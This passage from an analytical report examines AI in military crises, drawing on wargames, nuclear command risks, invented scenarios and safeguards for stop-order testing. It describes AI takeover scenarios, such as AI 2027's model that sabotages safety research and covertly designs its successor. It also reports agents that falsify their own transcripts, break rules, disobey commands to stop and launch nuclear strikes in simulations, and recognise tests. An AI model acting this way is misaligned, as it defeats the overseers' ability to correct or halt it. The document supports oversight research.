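The research organisation RAND tested the idea in a wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all sides had AI and autonomous forces. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

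The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyber-attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier was old-fashioned.
2. American and Japanese ships held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
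3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

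The American players said afterwards that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways the humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The list of moves suggests other causes too. The American players couldn't work out what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that attacking empty ships and aircraft carried little risk. Sinking the submarine seems to have been a deliberate choice by the American and Japanese players, who had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable. The game is therefore better evidence that people misread automated moves than that machines act too fast for people to keep up.

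The submarine also shows that human deaths can be a threshold in escalation. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. After the first human deaths, she says, "It was a different game."

The Americans and Japanese mostly let people make the decisions and put machines at risk, which RAND also considers less escalatory. China let machines decide and put people at risk, so its opponents struggled to interpret its moves and its losses included people. But the Americans and Japanese spent the game responding to China and then had to withdraw, so a commander who wanted to delegate more to machines could cite the same game as support.

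Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, but this didn't visibly impress China during the exercise near the Senkakus. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. This was one game with one group of players, though, and another group might have ignored the destroyer and withdrawn.

### Newer games

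In autumn 2025 Keating, a Vox journalist, played a senior Chinese general in a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the scenario, American and Chinese forces were crowded into the waters around Taiwan, and a naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. The players approved it but insisted that a human give the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed some of those aboard.

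Every group in the game required human approval throughout, however dangerous the crisis became. This is some evidence against the idea that pressure makes people hand over control, although the players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room. The malfunction was part of the game's script, so it doesn't show how often such systems would fail. The system acted without the approval its settings required, which makes the malfunction an accident in NDU Press's sense and means that requiring approval could not have prevented it.

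The Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security also ran a tabletop game about the uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft that the United States and China plan to send into the Pacific. Breaking Defense reports that the resulting study urged Washington to lead in setting rules to avoid collisions with Chinese craft. A collision between two uncrewed boats could plausibly start an escalation because neither side would know whether the other had intended it.

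### From conventional operations to nuclear forces

Software that coordinates only conventional forces can change what a leader believes about a nuclear threat, even if people remain in charge of nuclear decisions. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an elected leader who proposed giving up that control would face a public outcry.

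In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, writes that he sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considers its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. If a model misclassifies an object on a conventional radar, the error might reach a president's briefing without anyone in the room knowing that AI had produced it.

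*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, a purely conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk. Targeting software that ranks an enemy's communications sites by how much conventional traffic they carry might put a site that also carries nuclear orders at the top of its list. An experienced planner might know to leave that site alone, but the software would need someone to have recorded the site's nuclear role in its data. To the enemy, the attack would look like an attempt to cut off its nuclear forces before destroying them.

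Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating a hypothetical example of how ordinary coordination could have the same effect. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice is efficient by a staff's usual measures, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear. That judgement is harder because some missiles, including Russia's Oreshnik and several Chinese types, can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

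A state might also fear that its rival can find all its nuclear weapons. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND thought AI analysis of better sensor data could convince countries that their arsenals were vulnerable. A disarming strike would still be very difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that a mobile launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives, and that submarines are hard to track continuously. But these difficulties might not be enough to reassure a government that expected an attack.

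People can misread nuclear movements even without AI. In a simulation described by the Department of Defense (2014), the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrison to protect them. The American side mistook this for a signal of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines out of port. China then deployed submarines as a deliberate signal, but the Americans never received the intelligence about it. Software that merged the reports better might have detected the Chinese submarines, but it would still have had to infer why the missiles had moved.

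### What Petrov's decision shows

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983, later explained that the Oko satellite system had shown only five missiles, while he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Ground radars also hadn't confirmed the attack.

Stanislav Petrov had evidence from outside the Oko warning system, the competence to judge it, and enough freedom to report what he believed. An officer who had been trained to trust Oko, or who had no radar to compare it with, might have passed the alarm on. Petrov's decision is a better argument for giving people those conditions than for simply putting a person in the loop.

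He certainly kept a false report from reaching his superiors as a confirmed attack. Popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have doubted the report too.

Defense One compares Petrov's case to the flash crash and calls a person in the loop a "human circuit breaker". The two events differ because in 1983 a single Soviet system raised a false alarm and no American system was reacting to it. Petrov stopped the escalation before the American side became involved. If Soviet forces had gone on alert, American sensors might have detected it and American forces might have responded.

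People can also come close to continuing an escalation. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American depth charges struck the Soviet submarine B-59, which couldn't contact Moscow or any other ship. Keating recounts that its captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. A human was in the loop, but he had almost no reliable information and good reason to think he was under attack.

### Whether better information buys time

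AI could have given that captain, or Petrov, more information. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to think. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and a staff needs 10 minutes to detect and confirm it, which leaves the leader 15 minutes. If software cuts the staff's time to 4 minutes, the leader has 21 minutes and might use the extra time to discover that the alarm is false.

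Better information could also weaken each side's reactions to the other. If A's staff could see that B's radars came on 40 seconds after A's drones arrived, they might recognise this as a response to their own move and pull the drones back. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and the tracking of adversaries' forces. He still thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits if states use AI to make nuclear decisions much faster or to reduce the human role in them.

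The benefit depends on an armed force using AI to see faster without also acting faster. A headquarters that saves six minutes on detection loses that time if it then automates its response. Leaders must also trust the system. If early failures have made them distrust it, they may ignore a correct finding that an alarm is false.

Even a well-run warning system can make the other side more nervous. A government with sensors that track every mobile launcher in a rival's country might be confident that no attack is coming, and so have longer to think. But the rival might believe it could lose its launchers at any moment, and so would have less time to decide whether to use them.

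## Four crisis scenarios, step by step

Hurried reviewers, persistent agents and automated rivals are easier to study one at a time, but a crisis could involve all three at once. Following a crisis from start to finish helps show which decision mattered most and which assumption the scenario depends on. Two of the scenarios, the blockade and the missed ceasefire, are invented, including their numbers. The other two, the regional war and the shared failure, come from published conjecture.

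### A blockade with a deadline

A country's navy has closed a strait to its neighbour's oil tankers. At 06:00 the neighbour's prime minister announces that the tankers will sail through at 18:00, whatever the blockading navy does. The neighbour's naval headquarters has AI agents that propose movements for patrol boats, minehunters, drones and aircraft, and book the fuel for those movements. No agent may fire a weapon. Four officers review the proposals, which gives the headquarters 240 minutes of review time an hour.

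| Time | Movements proposed in the hour | Approval | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 40 | Each movement, 6 minutes | The prime minister sets the deadline |
| 07:00 | 60 | Each movement, 4 minutes | The blockading navy sends out more patrol boats |
| 08:00 | 80 | Each movement, 3 minutes | Drones follow the new boats and need fuel sooner |
| 09:00 | 120 | Each movement, 2 minutes | A queue forms, and a minehunter loses a suspected mine while it waits for permission |
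| 10:00 | 200 | Batches of 20, 24 minutes | The chief of staff introduces batches to clear the queue |
| 11:00 | 240 | Batches of 20, 20 minutes | An officer notices that one batch would leave the southern channel unwatched |
| 12:00 | 300 | Batches of 20, 16 minutes | A new shift takes over |
| 13:00 | 400 | Batches of 20, 12 minutes | The officers approve every batch unchanged |
| 14:00 | 600 | Exceptions only: 30, 8 minutes each | The commander lets the agents carry out anything they class as routine |
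| 15:00 | 600 | Exceptions only | Six minehunters, two jamming aircraft and a tanker aircraft go to the far end of the strait, each as a routine movement. The blockading navy brings out its missile launchers |
| 16:00 | 600 | Exceptions only | The commander asks what provoked the launchers. Her staff need 35 minutes to find out, and she orders a withdrawal at 16:35 |
| 17:00 | None | The commander directs the withdrawal | The aircraft turn back at once, but the minehunters need until 17:50 to get out of range. The launchers fire at 17:40 |

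Each change to the approval process solved a real problem. Batches improved the review at first, because the officer at 11:00 could see how 20 movements fitted together. But by 13:00 the officers had only 36 seconds for each movement. After 14:00, 570 movements an hour went out unread and the officers reviewed only the exceptions. They had eight minutes for each one, more than at any other time that day, and they probably felt that they had regained control.

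No agent exceeded its scope, but the combination of their actions was a mistake. Minehunters accompanied by jammers and a tanker look like the start of an assault rather than just a mine-clearing operation, and the other side reacted to what it saw.

The commander had to give the order by 16:25 for the minehunters to withdraw in time. She could have given it at 16:00, without knowing what had provoked the launchers, but that would have left the tankers without a cleared channel two hours before the deadline. Her decision at 14:00 was easier to get right, because she had time to specify which movements were never routine. On the four-level scale, this was a failed intervention. It lasted little more than an hour, but the loss of the ships sunk in that time was permanent.

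The story depends most on the assumption that an overloaded headquarters will cut back on checking rather than on movements. The commander could have limited the agents to 80 movements an hour. A public deadline makes that unattractive, for the same reasons that generally push commanders to delegate. But players in the Hoover Institution's wargame kept insisting on human approval as their crisis got worse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that such approval might still not amount to control.

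The setting has a precedent in the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, which killed ten sailors. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. *Machine Failing* also suggests that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. The collision is evidence that software can confuse a crew in crowded waters, but not that a headquarters would go from full approval to exceptions only in eight hours.

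### A force that misses the ceasefire

Thirty uncrewed boats guard the approaches to an island that two countries are fighting over. On Monday their headquarters orders them to stop enemy supplies from landing until another force relieves them. It also authorises the AI agents coordinating the boats to fire on supply ships if the boats lose contact with headquarters, because otherwise the enemy could stop the whole force with a jammer. On Tuesday a missile destroys the relay station that connects the boats to headquarters. On Wednesday the two governments sign a ceasefire that lets both sides feed their troops on the island. On Thursday night an enemy supply ship sails in with its lights on, and the boats sink it.

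Agents that operate well without their headquarters stay dangerous for longer. A pre-delegated missile battery might fire once, but these agents keep making plans, covering for boats that break down and rationing fuel. If all thirty boats patrolled continuously, they would run out of fuel in five days. The agents can extend that to about fifteen by rotating the boats and letting two-thirds drift with their engines off at a time.

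Headquarters had a working link until the missile struck on Tuesday, and could have used it to tell the agents what to do if the enemy stopped fighting. After the ceasefire, it could still have prevented the sinking by telling the enemy where the boats were and asking it to keep its ships in port, but a government that expected the ceasefire to collapse might hesitate to reveal the positions of thirty boats. This scenario is also a failed intervention, and it ends when a crewed ship reaches the boats with a valid order or the boats run out of fuel.

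The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that the news can't get through. Both governments now want the boats to know about the ceasefire, and the enemy can broadcast it on every frequency. For the scenario to work, the agents must either be unable to hear the news or refuse to accept it. Refusal is quite plausible, because a fake ceasefire is an obvious trick and a careful headquarters would have told the agents to ignore any order without its signature.

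People have behaved in this way. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. He dismissed leaflets announcing Japan's surrender as an enemy trick, and gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him of duty. Most soldiers who lost contact in 1945 stopped fighting sooner, and a human crew might have wondered why the supply ship had its lights on. An AI agent might wonder too, or it might explain the lights away, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the evidence that its targets were real. There is no public record of AI agents causing such an incident.

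### A regional war between weaker states

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't fought directly between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They argue that such wars could raise the risk of great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over advanced AI. They call the claim about loss of control their most speculative and decline to quantify it.

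They suggest three pathways to loss of control. A fictional defence ministry in the third year of a war can illustrate them. Half its planners have left the country or gone to the front.

The first pathway is pressure to deploy. The ministry needs help this month, so it connects poorly tested AI agents to its command, supply and intelligence systems. If safer systems are slower or less capable, a government that fears defeat has a reason to choose the less safe ones.

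The ministry then gives the agents riskier permissions and capabilities. They read secret messages, issue supply orders and act without approval, because the officials who used to handle this work have gone. A misaligned agent could use the messages to understand its situation and the orders to pursue its own aims, and its early misbehaviour could go unnoticed with no one approving its actions.

In the third pathway, people find it harder to detect and correct failures. Leaders who believe that an early lead in AI will decide the war make commitments that are hard to undo. The agents also interact with allies' software, the enemy's software and several groups of officials, so a failure may arise between systems that each work properly.

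By the fourth year, the agents are sending most of the fuel to one front and blaming the shortages elsewhere on sabotage. According to Kempkey and colleagues, an outsider trying to correct this has to observe that something is wrong, attribute it to the AI rather than to corruption or the enemy, and then intervene. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, all three would succeed only about half the time. Intervention may be the hardest step, because authority over the computers may be disputed, or they may be unsafe to reach.

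The ministry's last chance to take back control was while it still had enough people to run supplies by hand, and probably nobody recorded when that ended. The loss begins gradually but could reach the fourth level, where no one can bring the system back under control. This could happen even if the agents aren't especially clever, because a computer centre in territory held by a militia may be enough to cause it.

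Such a war could also draw in great powers. Kempkey and colleagues estimate that risk by multiplying four factors: how often suitable wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to a direct confrontation, and how often diplomacy fails to stop it. Even the second factor, which is well studied, is uncertain. States have honoured 23 to 30 per cent of their alliances counting every treaty obligation, but about 75 per cent counting only specific military commitments. During the Cold War no proxy war became a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues think this was partly because leaders had hours to decide and patrons could restrain or disown their proxies. Faster coordination could leave leaders less time to decide.

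They acknowledge several uncertainties. Making AI systems safe may not reduce their capability much, in which case the pressure to deploy unsafe systems would be weak. Leaders at war may prefer a predictable system to a powerful one. AI might strengthen a struggling ministry by improving its records and reducing corruption. It is also unclear how many leaders believe an early advantage would be decisive, or whether regional wars add much to the pressure from ordinary AI competition. Satellite images and other public information may also make failures in a war zone easier to see.

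This scenario depends on weaker states and armed groups getting highly capable AI. Drones have spread to such groups quickly. In Mexico, drone attacks by cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although Kempkey and colleagues note that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread between conflicts so far. Models that anyone can download would make access easier. But weak institutions also limit what an AI agent can do, because it can control very little in a ministry that keeps its fuel records on paper and sends orders by motorcycle.

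### A failure that many systems share

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines AI doing much of the work of companies, police forces and armies before many systems fail together. During training, developers search through a vast number of possible systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence would also perform well, since good work is a way to gain trust and responsibility. If developers select systems that seem well behaved, they may reward only the appearance of good behaviour. Christiano thinks it "very plausible" that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, but he doesn't know how often it would.

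People would fix small failures as they occurred, so they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them change course. Eventually they would depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Christiano expects the breakdown to come at a vulnerable moment, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyber-attack. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. That puts other systems in conditions unlike their training, and they fail too, as do many frightened people.

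Many systems can fail together without any of them seeking influence. Suppose 100 headquarters each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a crisis. If the failures are independent, one headquarters fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model and fail only when the same unusual data breaks it, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail. An armed force that knew only the average couldn't tell which situation it was in.

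The American early-warning centre, NORAD, reported nonexistent Soviet missiles several times (Borning, 1987). Between 1977 and 1985 it held over 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missiles, of which 1,152 went on to a second stage, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. People therefore stopped at least 94 per cent of the alerts at the first stage. They might have stopped fewer if a single AI model had both raised the alerts and advised them.

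Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They panic and respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions and may fail too.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how a misaligned system could gain military power. An American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its model Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

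In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike, and promises weapons that can resist them. Despite their discomfort, the generals agree to take humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. After an arms build-up, the two sides agree to replace their systems with a shared successor, but the deal is really between the AIs. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone. In the scenario's alternative ending, the committee slows down and humans stay in control.

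Fear of a rival's progress leads people to hand over research first, then political advice and finally weapons. The committee could have stopped Agent-4 if two members had voted the other way. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The generals take humans out of the loop after that date, so military delegation helps make the loss of control permanent but doesn't cause it. This is the most extreme form of the fourth level, and it requires a system whose hidden aims survive both training and inspection.

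Later assessments have mostly questioned how fast and how completely things would go wrong. In the comments on his essay, Christiano stood by the scenario of an ignored military order, calling it "basically accurate", but said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. Commenter Carl Shulman complained that readers could miss that AI ends up controlling the armies, and Christiano agreed that he had understated the outcome. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people couldn't simply reverse the delegation because by then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

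AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. If that ratio held, the scenario's last chance for human control would move from December 2027 to about May 2029, because the 32 months after publication in April 2025 would become 49. The ratio may not hold, since it describes a single year. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, says that hardly anyone associated with the scenario seems to expect events to move so fast. It also argues that the scenario puts too much emphasis on humanoid robots.

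A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI, and doubts that the final biological attack would work as described. If he is right, extinction is less likely, but an army that had lost control of its weapons would still be in serious trouble. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls AI 2027 effective fiction made to look like science. That is a fair warning against treating its dates and vote counts as evidence, but it doesn't refute the argument that a rival's progress could persuade people to keep using a suspect system.

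The best current evidence that many AI agents can fail together is the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part, though OpenAI could still shut them down. Nothing yet shows that a system can hide its aims for months while it gains military authority.

### Ranking the scenarios

The ranking by evidence is a judgement about how many of each scenario's necessary steps have already happened somewhere. Reversibility refers to the wider harm, since nobody can reverse the deaths.

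| Scenario | Basis | Present evidence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Invented timeline; precedents for hurried approval and accidents at sea | Strongest | Second: both navies remain ready to fight |
| Missed ceasefire | Invented; human precedent in Onoda | Second | Most reversible: both governments want the fighting to stop |
| Regional war | Published conjecture, with an invented ministry | Third | Third: the ministry must rebuild its staff during a war |
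| Shared failure or hidden aims | Published conjecture; precedents for false alarms and for agents misbehaving together | Weakest for hidden aims | Least reversible: possibly permanent |

The last row combines two dangers. A shared software fault with no hidden aims behind it has better evidence than the regional war, and people could probably recover from the fault if they still knew how to work without the software. A takeover by a misaligned system has the least evidence, but it could do permanent harm, so its low rank isn't a good enough reason to ignore it.

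The scenarios could also happen together. A blockade that went wrong would be the kind of conflict between states in which Christiano expects many systems to fail. If both navies' software then met untested conditions, the systems the commander needed to withdraw her minehunters might fail too.

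## Ways to keep authority over delegated operations

Most safeguards for AI agents slow an operation down, so commanders will be most tempted to drop them in a crisis, when they need them most. The blockade and the missed ceasefire are useful test cases because the agents in both did only what their headquarters had allowed.

### Permissions that expire

An agent needs permission for each thing it does, such as a credential that lets it book fuel or send a route to a boat. A headquarters can keep each permission narrow, such as by limiting it to six named boats south of a certain line, and set it to expire. The fuel depot's computer or the boat's own controller then enforces those limits by refusing any request outside them, even if the agent tries to exceed them. This helps contain agents that try to get around obstacles and helps prevent them from carrying out old orders that no longer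 fit the situation.

If the boats' authority to fire in the ceasefire scenario had expired 24 hours after they lost contact on Tuesday, they could have observed the supply ship on Thursday night but not fired on it. But an enemy who worked out the rule could jam the boats' communications for a day and then land anything it wanted without being fired on. A shorter limit makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it also reduces the time an enemy has to keep jamming.

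Renewing permissions also takes work. If a force holds 60 permissions that expire every four hours, and each renewal takes two minutes, its staff will spend 12 hours a day on renewals. In a crisis, someone will suggest extending them all until the crisis is over. Expiring permissions should still withstand pressure better than most safeguards, because the agent loses its authority unless someone renews it.

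They wouldn't have prevented the disaster in the blockade, where the movements were acceptable individually but not in combination. A limit on totals might have prevented it, such as allowing no more than two minehunters at the far end of the strait without the commander's agreement.

### Approval for acts that nobody can undo

Reviewers with 36 seconds per recommendation can't check much, so a headquarters might do better to require approval only for acts that are irreversible or likely to provoke the other side. If 10 of the 600 movements an hour in the blockade had needed approval, the four officers could have spent 24 minutes on each, and the other 590 would have gone ahead without delay.

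People should choose the ten before the crisis. They should base the list on what the enemy will see, because a list that named only weapons would have let the minehunters, jammers and tanker through. If the headquarters leaves the choice to the agents, it repeats the commander's mistake of letting them class movements as routine.

Commanders might well keep this safeguard in a crisis, as the players in the Hoover Institution's wargame did. But pressure can make refusing harder even when commanders keep the right to refuse. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on equipment for shooting down drones. Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The memo is about getting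 equipment to units and doesn't change the rules for using it. Still, an officer working under similar rules during a blockade would soon learn that approving a movement took less work than refusing it.

American targeting doctrine may also leave fewer decisions for people to approve. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That policy would be a version of this safeguard if the department specified which decisions are critical.

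### Forced pauses

A forced pause interrupts two automated systems that keep reacting to each other. In the fastest case of the earlier model, after ten minutes the latest move was 38 times as large as the first. If both systems had to stop for five minutes after every five reactions, there would be only ten reactions in that time, and the latest move would be about six times as large as the first. Each pause would also give officers on both sides five minutes to ask what was going on.

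Pauses slow operations more than any other safeguard, and an enemy that learns what triggers a pause can trigger one and attack. A headquarters can reduce this danger by pausing only movements towards the enemy, so that its units can still defend themselves or withdraw. Even then, a commander who expects an attack within minutes will probably switch the pause off unless she believes the other side is pausing too. Pauses therefore depend more than the other safeguards on an agreement between governments.

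### Independent records and practice without the AI

Keeping a record of what agents do takes almost no time, so commanders have little reason to stop doing it in a crisis. The record has to come from sources that the agents can't alter, such as fuel meters and radar tracks, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. In the blockade, the staff needed 35 minutes to find out what had provoked the missile launchers. If the staff had had records they could search in five minutes, the commander could have ordered the withdrawal at 16:05, and the minehunters would have been out of range by 17:20, twenty minutes before the launchers fired.

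Records help only if someone reads them in time to act. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September the Pentagon has required software teams to record which AI models and versions they use, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction covers software development and doesn't require a log of the orders an agent gives once the software is in use.

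Practising without the AI protects against gradual loss of control and lets a commander estimate how much capacity she would lose by shutting it off. If her staff plan the airlift by hand one day a month and manage 60 per cent of the usual flights, she can judge whether that would be enough for a few days. If they have never tried, she has to assume the worst, and she will probably leave the AI running even if she suspects a problem.

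This practice doesn't slow anyone down in a crisis, but it takes staff and exercise time in peacetime. Rivalry threatens it years before any crisis, when officials decide what to fund. Hegseth's January strategy already puts funding at risk for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. A headquarters can shorten its permissions or add reviewers on the first day of a crisis, but it can't train staff to replace the AI that quickly.

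### Testing a stop order

The commander also needs to know whether her agents will stop when she tells them to. In a realistic test, an officer gives the stop order at a random moment, without warning the staff who have to pass it on. The testers time how long the last unit takes to comply, using radar or fuel data instead of the agents' acknowledgements. The test counts as a failure if any unit or sub-agent is still working on the cancelled task when the time limit expires.

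Testers have to decide beforehand what stopping means for each unit. A patrol boat can drift, but a minehunter halfway through a minefield needs a safe way out, and an aircraft needs somewhere to land.

Suppose the order works in all of *n* independent trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

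(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

If a stop order works in all 60 trials, the trials show only that it fails less than about 5 per cent of the time. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, a commander who gave 20 stop orders during a war should expect one to fail. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the order fails in one of the 60 trials, they show only that the rate is below about 8 per cent.

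The trials also have to include the conditions in which a stop order is most likely to fail. A deadline can change how a model behaves, as it did with GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear games. Jamming can block the order, so testers need to see what the agents do when they receive no signal. An order may also reach the main agent but not the sub-agents it has given work to.

Suppose testers run 64 trials, eight for each combination of deadline or no deadline, working or jammed link, and one agent or several. If all 64 are clean, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is a little under 5 per cent. But only eight trials combined a deadline, a jammed link and several agents, and eight clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials.) A crisis is likely to bring all three conditions together, so testers should run most of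 their trials that way. They should also vary the scenario, because they may learn little more from running an identical one 60 times than from running it once.

The results are even weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises half of the 60 trials as tests and always stops in those. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it would behave in real operations, which doubles the bound to about 10 per cent, and the testers probably won't know which 30 they are. If the agent recognises every trial, a perfect score is no evidence that it would obey in a war.

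One partial remedy is to give occasional stop orders during real but routine work, such as a peacetime supply run, so that the agent can't recognise the test by noticing that the supplies are fake. Another is to use a stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation, such as cancelling its credentials or cutting power to its servers.

There is evidence that telling a model to stop isn't enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations that Xu and colleagues ran with 12 language models, in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning didn't remove the risk. The simulations don't show how often an agent would disobey in a headquarters, but they are a good reason to test separately whether an agent obeys an order to stop and whether the technical cut-off works.

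It also matters who runs the tests. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A similar command proposed in a Senate bill would have its own authority to conduct operational tests (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). An organisation responsible for fielding uncrewed systems quickly would then also judge whether people could stop them. Testers from outside the command would have less reason to be lenient.

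### Treating agents as subordinates

A War on the Rocks essayist who runs dozens of AI agents at home would rely on trust more than on restrictions. He wants the Pentagon to place agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that the unit controls. Commanders would give more freedom to an agent that performs well when cut off, as they do with a good lieutenant.

This approach addresses the loss of a communications link, which is the situation that expiring permissions handle worst. An agent whose permissions have expired is useless, while a good subordinate would keep stopping supply ships and still notice that the war had ended. The approach doesn't slow operations. Commanders would also keep using it under strategic pressure, but only because that pressure already pushes them toward it.

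Qualifying agents on real missions is a good idea, partly because there is no test for the agent to recognise. But most real missions are routine. A hundred supply runs without a failure show that an agent fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of supply runs. They are very little evidence of what it would do if it heard about a ceasefire over a jammed radio.

The record also applies to only one model, whereas a lieutenant keeps her experience when she moves to a new unit. If a unit followed Hegseth's 30-day target and changed models every month, it would need to complete two missions a day to record 60 with each model.

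A War on the Rocks essay notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command". The essayist argues that respect requires discretion, meaning the choice to follow a rule or break it. Discretion works fairly well with people, who usually understand why the rule exists and can face a court martial. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke rules when a task seemed to require it, which alarmed their makers. Holding the commander responsible may make her more careful about which agents she uses, but it doesn't let her recall an autonomous boat she can't contact.

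The essayist is more cautious in practice than his argument suggests. He runs Qwen3.6, a Chinese model, on his own computers, and says he trusts it because he can limit the risk with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on its tools. These are narrow permissions and stop orders, so his proposal makes more sense as a way to decide how much permission an agent should have than as a replacement for permissions.

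If a unit runs the model on its own machines, no supplier can change or withdraw it, and an enemy can't disable it by cutting the link to a distant data centre. But the supplier can't monitor the model either, which removes a safeguard. OpenAI's monitoring software raised the alarm when one of the company's agents got online on 20 September.

### American rules on weapons

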